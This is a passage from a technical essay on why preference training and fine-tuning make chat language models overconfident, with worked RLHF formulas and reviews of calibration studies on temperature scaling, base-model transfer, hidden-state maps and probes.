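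Researchers don't seem to have run this comparison. The closest result is the breakdown by subject that He and colleagues give for Llama-2-Chat (70B). Popular errors can't easily explain the model's ECE of 0.26 in abstract algebra, because most people have no opinions about that subject.

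## Is the overconfidence simply what preference training rewards?

Preference training can raise the probability a model gives to the answer "Jupiter" from 60% to 93% without giving it any new information about planets, so the rewards alone could make a chat model overconfident. This explanation fits supervised fine-tuning less well, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and still tends to raise confidence. A good explanation has to cover both.

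### How a reward sharpens the probabilities

RLHF usually raises the average reward of the model's replies while penalising the model for moving away from where it started. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model, $\pi$ for the model in training and $r(y)$ for the reward of a reply $y$. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

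$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a calibrated base model gives Jupiter 0.6, Saturn 0.2, and Mars and Neptune 0.1 each. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. Among all the questions that look like this one to the model, its favourite option is right 60% of the time, so choosing that option earns 0.6 on average. The others earn 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives:

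| Answer | Base probability | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.6 | 20.09 | 12.05 | 0.93 |
| Saturn | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Mars | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Neptune | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The model's favourite answer is still right on 60% of such questions, but its confidence has gone up to 93%.

The change increases the expected reward because the model is rewarded for the answer it samples. Sampling from the base probabilities gives the right answer 42% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), and sampling from the new ones does so 57% of the time. Always answering Jupiter would raise this to 60%, but the last step to complete certainty would add more penalty than reward. A weaker penalty moves the optimum closer to certainty. Jupiter gets 0.70 at $\beta = 1$, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.1, which may be one reason the overconfidence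 varies so much between developers' recipes.

So the 93% is the rate at which the policy chooses Jupiter. More generally, Korbak and colleagues distinguish a generative model, which should capture a whole distribution, from a policy, which should pick the best action. They show that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They also mention calibrated uncertainty as a reason to keep the full distribution.

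Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' theorem, with $\pi_0$ as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. The evidence here is the assumption that the reply is good by the standard of the reward. This is not evidence about planets, so it doesn't justify the model's 93%. In the example, Jupiter's average reward is the 0.6 that the base model had already assigned, so treating it as a further reason to favour Jupiter would count the same information twice.

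Real training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. The example also assumes that training rewards correct letters, whereas most preference data compares whole replies on many qualities. The formula shows which way the rewards push the model's confidence, but it can't predict how overconfident a particular chat model will be.

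### When the raters disagree

In standard RLHF, the reward model assumes that the share of raters who prefer reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. The reward model gives the first reply a slightly higher score, so a policy that maximised reward without a penalty would produce it every time. They call this extreme case "preference collapse."

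A KL penalty only reduces the effect. Xiao and colleagues imagine people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, and a language model that prefers apples by 90% to 10%. If the starting model has no preference, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives 70% only when $\beta$ is exactly 1. It gives 90% at a $\beta$ of about 0.39 and nearly 99% at 0.2. If the starting model already prefers apples by 80% to 20%, even a $\beta$ of 1 gives 90%, because the formula multiplies the two preferences. The distortion can therefore arise even when the reward model is accurate.

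Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus of $-\ln \pi(y)$, which favours variety. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ and reproduces the 70–30 split. In their experiments, this reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 (7B), and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. But a model that matches raters can still be miscalibrated about facts, since raters can share an error.

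Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that a model which has learned to favour one reply in each training pair will do the same with pairs it hasn't seen, and eventually with the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. It then puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. This is plausible and fits the near-certainty of some chat models on MMLU. But their experiments show that the models are overconfident and how to repair them, not whether preventing the collapse during preference training would have kept them calibrated.

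### A reward for sounding sure

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that post-training favours an assistant that sounds sure of itself, which the distortion reading needed. This evidence concerns the model's stated confidence, not its answer probabilities.

They compared two supervised fine-tuned models with versions that had also undergone preference training, one by DPO and the other by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The models with only supervised fine-tuning used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top.

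Leng and colleagues took replies from a test set for reward models and added a random confidence score to each. When the reward models compared two copies of the same reply, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, they consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the test set marked the reply as good or bad. When a bad reply had a high score and a good reply had a low one, the reward models picked the bad reply much more often than they had without the scores.

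This is good evidence for the cause, because the replies were otherwise identical. Leng and colleagues also repeated the training after correcting the bias. In one method, they trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence scores on good replies and low ones on bad replies. PPO with the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, their Llama 3 (8B) model's ECE was 6.44 percentage points lower and its accuracy 2.73 points higher.

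A control run that used the same requests for confidence scores but kept the old reward model was less well calibrated than the run with the corrected reward model. The reward therefore made a difference beyond practice at giving scores. None of this explains why the probability of an answer letter rises when nobody asks for a confidence score. The two kinds of overconfidence may have separate causes within the same training.

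### Rewarding only correct answers

Perhaps models become overconfident because raters reward style, and rewarding correct answers instead would preserve calibration. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can test this, since a program can check the final answer. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

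As training went on, their model solved more problems, but its confidence became a worse guide to which solutions were right. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, and calibration by how often a right solution had higher confidence than a wrong solution to the same problem. This is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Unlike ECE, AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model that gave right answers 99% confidence and wrong ones 98% would have a perfect AUC, but a high ECE if it was often wrong.

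Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified form of GRPO increases the average gap in confidence between right and wrong solutions, and that this can make the ranking worse. Suppose the gap is 2 in one pair of solutions and 0.2 in another. Changing the gaps to 3 and −0.3 raises their sum from 2.2 to 2.7 but puts the second pair in the wrong order. They replaced the gap with $-\ln(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$, where $t$ is the gap and $\tau$ sets how quickly the benefit of widening it shrinks. With $\tau = 1$, the same change lowers the total from −0.73 to −0.90, so the new objective penalizes it. In their experiments, calibration improved by up to 15% over GRPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, at similar or better accuracy.

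The sharpening formula doesn't predict this result. According to the formula, training makes every right solution to a training problem more probable relative to every wrong one, which should improve their ranking. Wang and colleagues think the ranking gets worse because GRPO overfits easy problems and makes the model more confident in both right and wrong solutions. They also left out the KL penalty, as is common with GRPO.

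A reward for truth therefore isn't enough to keep a model's confidence informative. This complicates Hofweber and colleagues' proposal that training for truth can turn a network's internal states into beliefs. If they are right, the same training could both give a model beliefs and make its token probabilities a worse guide to those beliefs.

### Comparing the objectives

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that training with a proper scoring rule would keep a model calibrated and that training with a preference objective might not. They tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO on top of that. On open questions, with confidence measured over 50 sampled answers, the DPO model was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better. Testing each stage is more informative than comparing a base model with a finished chat model, because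 it shows that calibration worsened at the last stage. However, the test covered only one model lineage, and the DPO stage also added new data and more training.

*Know When You’re Wrong* removes the difference in data. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a chat model, on the same data for seven tasks by supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO, with 1,600 steps each. Four of the tasks have fixed answer labels, so the model's confidence is a rescaled answer probability. The averages over those four are:

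| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 82.0 | 0.165 | 0.79 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.7 | 0.022 | 0.86 |
| GRPO | 85.5 | 0.139 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 0.120 | 0.79 |

Here the AUC compares right and wrong answers across different questions.

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. On these figures, ECE fell under both, but only because the models got more answers right. If the miscalibration was all overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 98.5% for the original model and 99.4% after either GRPO or DPO. Of the three methods, only supervised fine-tuning lowered average confidence, to at most 91%.

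The original Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning and was already poorly calibrated, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning did correct the model's overconfidence, while two reward-based methods given the same data did not.

### Why supervised fine-tuning can raise confidence too

Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning generally hurt calibration, and in He and colleagues' tests confidence rose during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Since supervised fine-tuning uses a proper scoring rule, these results suggest that such a rule is not enough to preserve calibration.

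He and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to fine-tuning data that gives only one answer to each question, always the intended one. The loss on a question is lowest when that answer has a probability of 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Reward models have a similar problem. If raters judge each pair of replies only once, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(d)$, where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$ and $d$ is the preferred reply's lead in reward. The loss is 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 0.007 for a lead of 5. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so a single comparison sets no limit on how large the lead should be.

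One-sided training data can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining text is one-sided too. An exam question on a web page is normally followed by one answer, yet base models are calibrated. The difference is probably how far a model can fit answers it couldn't have predicted. In pretraining, it sees so much text that it can't get far by memorising. If it sees a few thousand questions several times, it can memorise the answers, and then it isn't penalised for being certain on those questions. It may stay just as certain on new questions, even though it hasn't memorised their answers. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this, since one pass over the OpenAssistant data improved calibration on MMLU and further passes undid the gain.

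He and colleagues ran an experiment that separates learning the reply format from learning the answer. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, a base model, on pairs of questions from Quora. For each pair, the model had to say whether the questions were duplicates by choosing a lettered option in brackets. The reply therefore began with an opening bracket, which is part of the format, followed by a letter, which gives the answer.

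They trained three versions with the same cross-entropy loss, applied only to the bracket in the first, only to the letter in the second, and to both in the third. To keep the model from memorising a single layout, they varied the bracket style and labelled the options with capital letters, small letters or numbers. They also used LoRA to limit how much the network could change. Then they tested all three versions on MMLU, whose exam questions are unrelated to duplicate questions on Quora.

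The version trained only on the bracket learned to answer in the right format. Its accuracy, confidence and ECE with no solved examples in the prompt were close to those of the original model with five. The other two versions were overconfident, much like ordinary chat models.

This experiment used no ranked replies, no reward model and no training data describing a helpful assistant. Brief training on answering duplicate questions still made the model too sure about law and medicine. Overconfidence can therefore arise without preference training, an improper objective or a chat persona, which weakens any reading that treats the persona as essential. LoRA didn't prevent the damage, although it had seemed to protect calibration in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

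The experiment used only one fairly old model and one narrow task. Training on the bracket also shifted the probability of the letters, and training on the letters shifted that of the bracket, so the two tokens only roughly separate format from answer. He et al. call their training schemes a proof of concept because the format of an open-ended reply isn't confined to a single token.

### Can a different objective restore calibration?

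The training-objective reading predicts that a later stage with a suitable objective should remove the overconfidence while leaving the persona much as it was.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues tried this on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They had deliberately chosen models that were poorly calibrated after preference training, so the starting errors aren't typical of chat models in general. They fine-tuned each one on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. The ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same sets fell sharply:

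| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

On a science test whose questions were not used in training, the ECE fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. The fine-tuned models also remained decent assistants, with GPT-4 preferring their replies to the original models' 46% to 62% of the time. Calibration could therefore be good or bad without users noticing much change in the persona.

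Xiao and colleagues call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, but an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference to these results, and they left it out. The results came from training with plain cross-entropy. A model trained on the penalty alone ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

Training a base model on answer letters ruined its calibration in He and colleagues' experiment, while training chat models on answer letters with the same loss repaired theirs in this one. The difficulty of the training questions most likely explains this apparent contradiction. Judging whether two questions are duplicates is easy to learn, so high confidence is soon justified there, and the model then carries it over to exam questions where it isn't. The chat models in the repair experiment were trained on hard exam questions. If a model gives its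 answer 95% probability and is right 60% of the time, its average loss is about 1.23, treating all other answers as one. Lowering the 95% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.67. Because this reduction is so large, training will lower the model's confidence before it teaches the model much else.

Too much fitting reverses the benefit. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on the first test rose as high as 90%, but calibration was poor unless they added the explicit penalty. With the penalty, Llama 3.1 Tulu's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on that test but only from 78% to 80% on the science test. This difference suggests that the model was fitting those question sets more than learning many new facts.

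These repairs give the model correct answers to learn from. It would be a purer test to keep reinforcement learning and change only the reward, for instance by using the Brier score. Let the model write an answer and a confidence $s$, and set $c = 1$ if the answer is right and $c = 0$ if it is wrong. The reward could be

$$R = c - (s - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $s = p$, where it equals $p^2$. For Jupiter, with $p = 0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.24. Answering Saturn can't earn more than 0.04 on average, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

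Leng and colleagues' second correction doesn't have this property. It leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward directly:

$$R = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, and $\Delta$ is a running average of such rewards. A reply that states 0.9 gains 0.8 if it is one point above average and loses 0.8 if it is one point below. This discourages confident bad replies, and it lowered the ECE. But the adjustment is linear in $s$, so a model that fully exploited it would state 1 whenever it expected its reply to score above average and 0 otherwise. Leng and colleagues' gains may depend on stopping training well before the model behaves this way.

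Even the Brier reward would calibrate only the confidence the model states. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under it is to answer Jupiter every time and state 60%. The token B would then have a probability near 1, so the answer probability would be as overconfident as before. This holds for any reward that depends only on the sampled reply, because the average reward is then the average of fixed rewards weighted by the reply probabilities, which is highest when all the probability is on the best reply. Cross-entropy avoids the problem by scoring the probability directly. The original prediction was therefore too simple, because rewarding calibration can restore it only in the quantity that the objective scores.

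### The cause of a probability and its meaning

This account would explain why a chat model is more confident than its base model but only slightly more accurate, and why its overconfidence varies with the training recipe and can be reduced by training on a few thousand questions. It still doesn't explain what the 60% was.

A student who has to mark one answer on an exam, and thinks Jupiter has a 60% chance of being right, would mark Jupiter every time the question came up if she learned nothing in between. Nobody would call her overconfident, because how often she chooses Jupiter doesn't measure her credence in it. The chat model's 93% may be a choice of this kind. That would be equally consistent with a network that has a credence of 0.6 and uses it to choose, and with one that has no credence, where training has merely strengthened whichever token was already ahead.

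The origin of the base model's 60% doesn't settle whether it is a credence either. Next-token prediction penalises probabilities that don't match the frequencies, so training can explain the match without assuming that the model has beliefs. But feedback also makes people calibrated. A weather forecaster whose pay depends on her Brier score will learn to say 70% on the kinds of days when it rains 70% of the time. Her pay explains her accuracy, but it doesn't show that she has no opinion about tomorrow's rain.

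These objectives could make a network overconfident whether or not it had credences, so the overconfidence is little evidence either way. The sharpening formula computes the new probabilities from the old ones, so with a known reward and a known $\beta$ one could calculate the original 60% from the 93%. But knowing the reward isn't enough to determine whether a trained network keeps enough of the original weighting for anyone to recover it. That requires examining the network.

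## Does a calibrated estimate survive inside the chat model?

The ranking of answers by confidence usually survives. In the chat models that researchers have repaired, more confident answers are still right more often than less confident ones, and dividing the raw scores by a single number brings the probabilities roughly back into line with accuracy. The distortion reading requires more than this ranking, because it holds that the network still has a credence near 60% about Jupiter. So far, the repairs have set the level of confidence using either an answer key or another network, both of which are outside the chat model.

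### One temperature for every question

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities by choosing the temperature $T$ that divides its raw scores $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The most probable option stays the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result.

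In the earlier example of a reward for right answers, training moved Jupiter from 0.60 to 0.93. A temperature of 2.5 nearly reverses this:

| Answer | Before training | After training | After training, $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.60 | 0.932 | 0.61 |
| Saturn | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.18 |
| Mars | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| Neptune | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

The match isn't exact, because the reward didn't widen every gap between the options by the same factor. The temperature needed also depends on the strength of the penalty used in training. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), Jupiter would have ended at 99%. A temperature of 2.5 would then lower it only to 79%, and getting back to 60% would take a temperature of about 4.1. Someone who sees only the 93% or the 99% can't tell which temperature to use.

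Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed their RLHF models' calibration on three evaluations. They note that in earlier work on gender bias, RLHF models also scored much like a plain language model run at a lower temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

Changing the temperature can't add information about which answers are right. Suppose a chat model's confidence ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, but 70% of its answers were right at every level. Scaling would lower and spread out the confidences, but accuracy would stay at 70%, so most of the points would still lie off the diagonal. Since the scaled curves came close to the diagonal, the RLHF models' confidence must still have separated answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely.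 But one can only tell that 2.5 was the right temperature by checking the curves against an answer key.

A temperature of 2.5 worked well overall when He and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-Chat (70B), but the best temperature could differ greatly between tasks. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, also argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, so a model needs a new one for each. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* trains a small add-on to predict a temperature for every token, because the shift after RLHF varies so much.

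This is a problem for the simplest version of the distortion reading, on which post-training exaggerates every credence in the same way. If it did, one temperature should undo the exaggeration on every task. A defender can reply that the exaggeration varies by topic, or that the base model wasn't equally calibrated on every task. Both replies are plausible, but in either case the repaired probability depends on a correction that someone has chosen for that task.

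### The right order with the wrong numbers

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, called AUC in the earlier results. It counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions with two options each. On ten of them it is 99.6% confident and gets nine right, and on the other ten it is 73% confident and gets six right. Its ECE is about 0.11. A temperature of 2.5 turns the two confidences into 90% and 60%, which lowers the ECE to zero. There are 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which make 75 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 36 pairs, the lower in 6, and the same in 33, so the AUROC is (36 + 16.5)/75 = 0.70, both before and after scaling. (With more than two options, scaling can swap the order of some questions, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.)

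*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) criticises ECE for ignoring this kind of separation, so it reports ECE before and after fitting a temperature, along with a measure of how well confidence picks out the right answers. Even with a fitted temperature, GPT-4's token probabilities were less well calibrated than the percentages it stated in words. So a chat model's token probabilities aren't always the easiest way to recover whatever estimate survives in it.

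Nor does the ordering always survive intact. In the mathematics experiments, GRPO damaged the ordering itself, and no temperature would have mended that.

### Taking the scale from a base model

If the base model is well calibrated, one can use it to set the chat model's temperature. He et al. did this for Llama-2-Chat (70B) with only five questions per task. They put the questions in all 120 possible orders and, for each order, showed both models the first four with answers and compared their probabilities on the fifth. They then chose the temperature that brought the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

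This was the only method they compared that improved on the unadjusted model in all seven tasks. Fitting a temperature to the five correct answers failed on some tasks, because a model's accuracy on five questions is a poor guide to its accuracy in general. The base model's probabilities are more informative because each is already an estimate of how often such answers are right. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where the base model is well calibrated.

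Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tried to calibrate the chat model without labelled answers. When they simply matched its confidence to the base model's on unlabelled questions, the chat model could become badly underconfident because of the questions on which the two models disagreed.

Suppose the base model gives Jupiter 40% and Saturn 60% on a two-option question, while the chat model favours Jupiter. Temperature scaling never changes which option leads, so it can't put Jupiter below 50% in the chat model. The closest it can get to 40% is 50%, which requires an infinite temperature. Enough disagreements of this kind push the temperature shared by all questions too high. With four options, however, a finite temperature fits better if both models divide nearly all the probability between the same two. Luo and colleagues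 therefore go too far in claiming that, for any number of options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's favourite less than an equal share.

Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where both models chose the same answer. On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, the average ECE fell about as far as it did with labelled answers:

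| Chat model | ECE before (%) | Temperature from base model (%) | Temperature from labelled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Yi 1.5 (34B) | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

The labelled method would probably do better with more data, since MMLU provides only a few validation questions per subject.

They also recalibrated three versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) that the research institute Ai2 had released from successive stages of post-training. On a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO, and 25.2% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. With a separate temperature for each version, the ECEs were between 4.6% and 6.0%, and the Brier scores were 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. The nearly equal Brier scores suggest that DPO changed the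 scale of the model's confidence without destroying much of the information in it, unless a gain in accuracy hid the loss. This is some of the best evidence that an ordering survives preference fine-tuning.

### A repair from another company's model

OpenAI has never released a base model for GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used other companies' base models to set its temperature. On the medical questions, using Google's Gemma 3 (12B) lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B) lowered it to 7.8%, and using Meta's Llama 3 (8B) lowered it to 8.0%.

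Setting GPT-4o's confidence by Gemma's works because, when the two models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. If Gemma is well calibrated on those questions and its average confidence is 75%, then about 75% of GPT-4o's answers to them are right too, so Gemma's confidence gives an estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy without an answer key. The repair can't work by undoing what post-training did to a credence the two models once shared, because GPT-4o wasn't made from any of these models. The same reasoning about matching answers applies to repairs that use a chat model's own base model, so their success doesn't show that they recover an inherited credence either.

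The ordering of GPT-4o's answers by confidence can still support the distortion reading, because Gemma contributes only one number for the whole test and the differences in confidence between questions come from GPT-4o. But a credence also has a level. Someone who is surer about Jupiter than about the capital of Australia, but has no definite level of confidence in either, doesn't know whether to pay $60 or $95 for the ticket on Jupiter. If Gemma has to supply the level, the repaired 60% is poor evidence that GPT-4o had a credence of 0.6.

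### Mapping the chat model's states back

Perhaps the level is still in the network but doesn't reach the output. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The output layer computes the raw scores from the last layer's hidden state.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tried to recover a base model's final hidden states from those of its chat version. They gave both models the same questions, along with the chat model's answers, and recorded the final hidden state at each token. They then fitted a linear map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant) from the chat model's states to the base model's, using no information about which answers were right. To estimate confidence in an answer, they passed the mapped states through the base model's output layer and averaged the probabilities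 of the answer's tokens.

On TriviaQA, the map lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 (8B)'s chat version from 0.173 to 0.039. The base model's ECE on the same answers was 0.031, so the map did almost as well. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the map lowered the ECE only from 0.453 to 0.249, but the base model's ECE was about the same, at 0.246.

Part of the remaining error may come from averaging token probabilities. If a model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.40 and then "Armstrong" 0.98, the average is 0.69, but the probability of the whole name is 0.39. A temperature fitted with labelled answers brought the ECE on Natural Questions down to 0.046, much lower than the base model's. It also gave a better Brier score, 0.174 against 0.235. So the chat model's confidence contained useful information on that dataset, but its scale was again wrong.

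The map's success on TriviaQA comes closer to what the distortion reading predicts than any temperature does, because it shows that the chat model's final states contain enough to approximate the base model's probabilities. But the base model supplied both the target and the output layer. Llama 3.1 (8B) has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has almost 17 million adjustable entries, and the map could learn something that the chat model doesn't compute. The repair of GPT-4o suggests a control, which is to fit the same kind of map from an unrelated chat model to Llama's base model. If that worked equally well, the original map's success would show only that capable models represent similar information about questions, not that Llama's chat version had kept its base model's estimate.

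### Directions for truth and neurons for confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied what post-training leaves unchanged inside a network. They gave base and chat models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states that points from false to true.

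The directions from the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) were very similar. Du and colleagues used the base model's direction to classify statements from the chat model's hidden states, always testing on a topic not used to find the direction. Its accuracy on six topics ranged from 81% to 99%, and on each topic it was within four percentage points of that of the chat model's own direction.

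They also added the direction to the chat model's hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model judged whether statements were true. This shifted its answers from false to true, or from true to false. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and the chat model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88.

The direction for refusing requests did not carry over, even though the chat model began as a copy of the base model. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Post-training had changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth.

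This is good evidence that a distinction between true and false statements survives post-training. It says less about degrees of belief. Du and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous statements, and they measured how often the classifier was right and not whether its probabilities were calibrated. The classifier computes

$$p = \sigma(h \cdot t)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $t$ is the direction and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. Doubling the length of $t$ would leave every classification the same but push all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Two models could therefore share a direction perfectly and still differ in how confident they are.

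Du and colleagues investigated whether entropy neurons were the source of the extra confidence. These neurons are in a network's last layers and have large weights, but they hardly affect which token scores highest. They scale all the raw scores together, much like a temperature. If post-training had made the chat model overconfident by altering these neurons, researchers would know where the distortion happens and could try to reverse it.

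Du and colleagues compared the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model across five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families. In each pair, eight to ten of the neurons were the same, and the shared ones had nearly identical properties. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That goes a little too far, because the comparison covers the neurons' output weights and not how strongly they respond to a question. The same neurons could be more or less active in the chat model. The result does rule out a simple replacement or rewiring of these neurons, but the source of the overconfidence inside the network remains unknown.

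### What a probe adds

A more direct way to look for an underlying estimate is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the state's numbers, was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. This held on four sets of factual questions, in two families of reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters.

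A well-calibrated probe has not necessarily found the model's real credence, because its scale comes from training on answers that researchers have marked right or wrong. The standard method, logistic regression, chooses the weights and a constant so that the probe's average prediction on the training questions equals the share of right answers, whatever the hidden states contain. If the hidden states were pure noise, a probe trained on plenty of questions would learn to predict that share every time, and its ECE on similar questions would be close to zero. We therefore learn about the network from how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, and almost nothing from its calibration on familiar questions.

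New kinds of questions are a better test, and on them a probe's calibration tends to fail before its ranking does. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were off. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in base models, though they trained the whole network rather than just a probe. After training on quiz questions alone, their largest model's predictions of its own success had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but a Brier score of 0.19. When the training also included arithmetic and other tasks, the AUROC rose to 0.99 and the Brier score fell to 0.04. On a test of completing passages, the model trained only on quiz questions almost always predicted failure. If these probes were reading a stored credence, we would expect its scale to carry over from quizzes to arithmetic.

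Even a probe that ranks well may not have found an estimate that the model uses. A hidden state contains information about the topic, the rarity of the names and the length of the question, because these help to predict text. From the labels, a probe can learn that the model does badly on law and well on marketing, and combine such clues into an estimate that exists only in the probe. Simple probes are less able to do this. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in five open models, and interprets this as a sign that the hidden states already encode the information in a simple form. But the neural networks overfitted, with only 600 training examples in each domain, so their poor results are weak evidence for that interpretation. A linear probe can also combine topic and rarity, since this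 takes only a weighted sum.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently, and it chose among a model's answers about as well as a majority vote. A probe would behave this way if it mainly measured how likely the model was to repeat an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires only that kind of estimate, not a credence.

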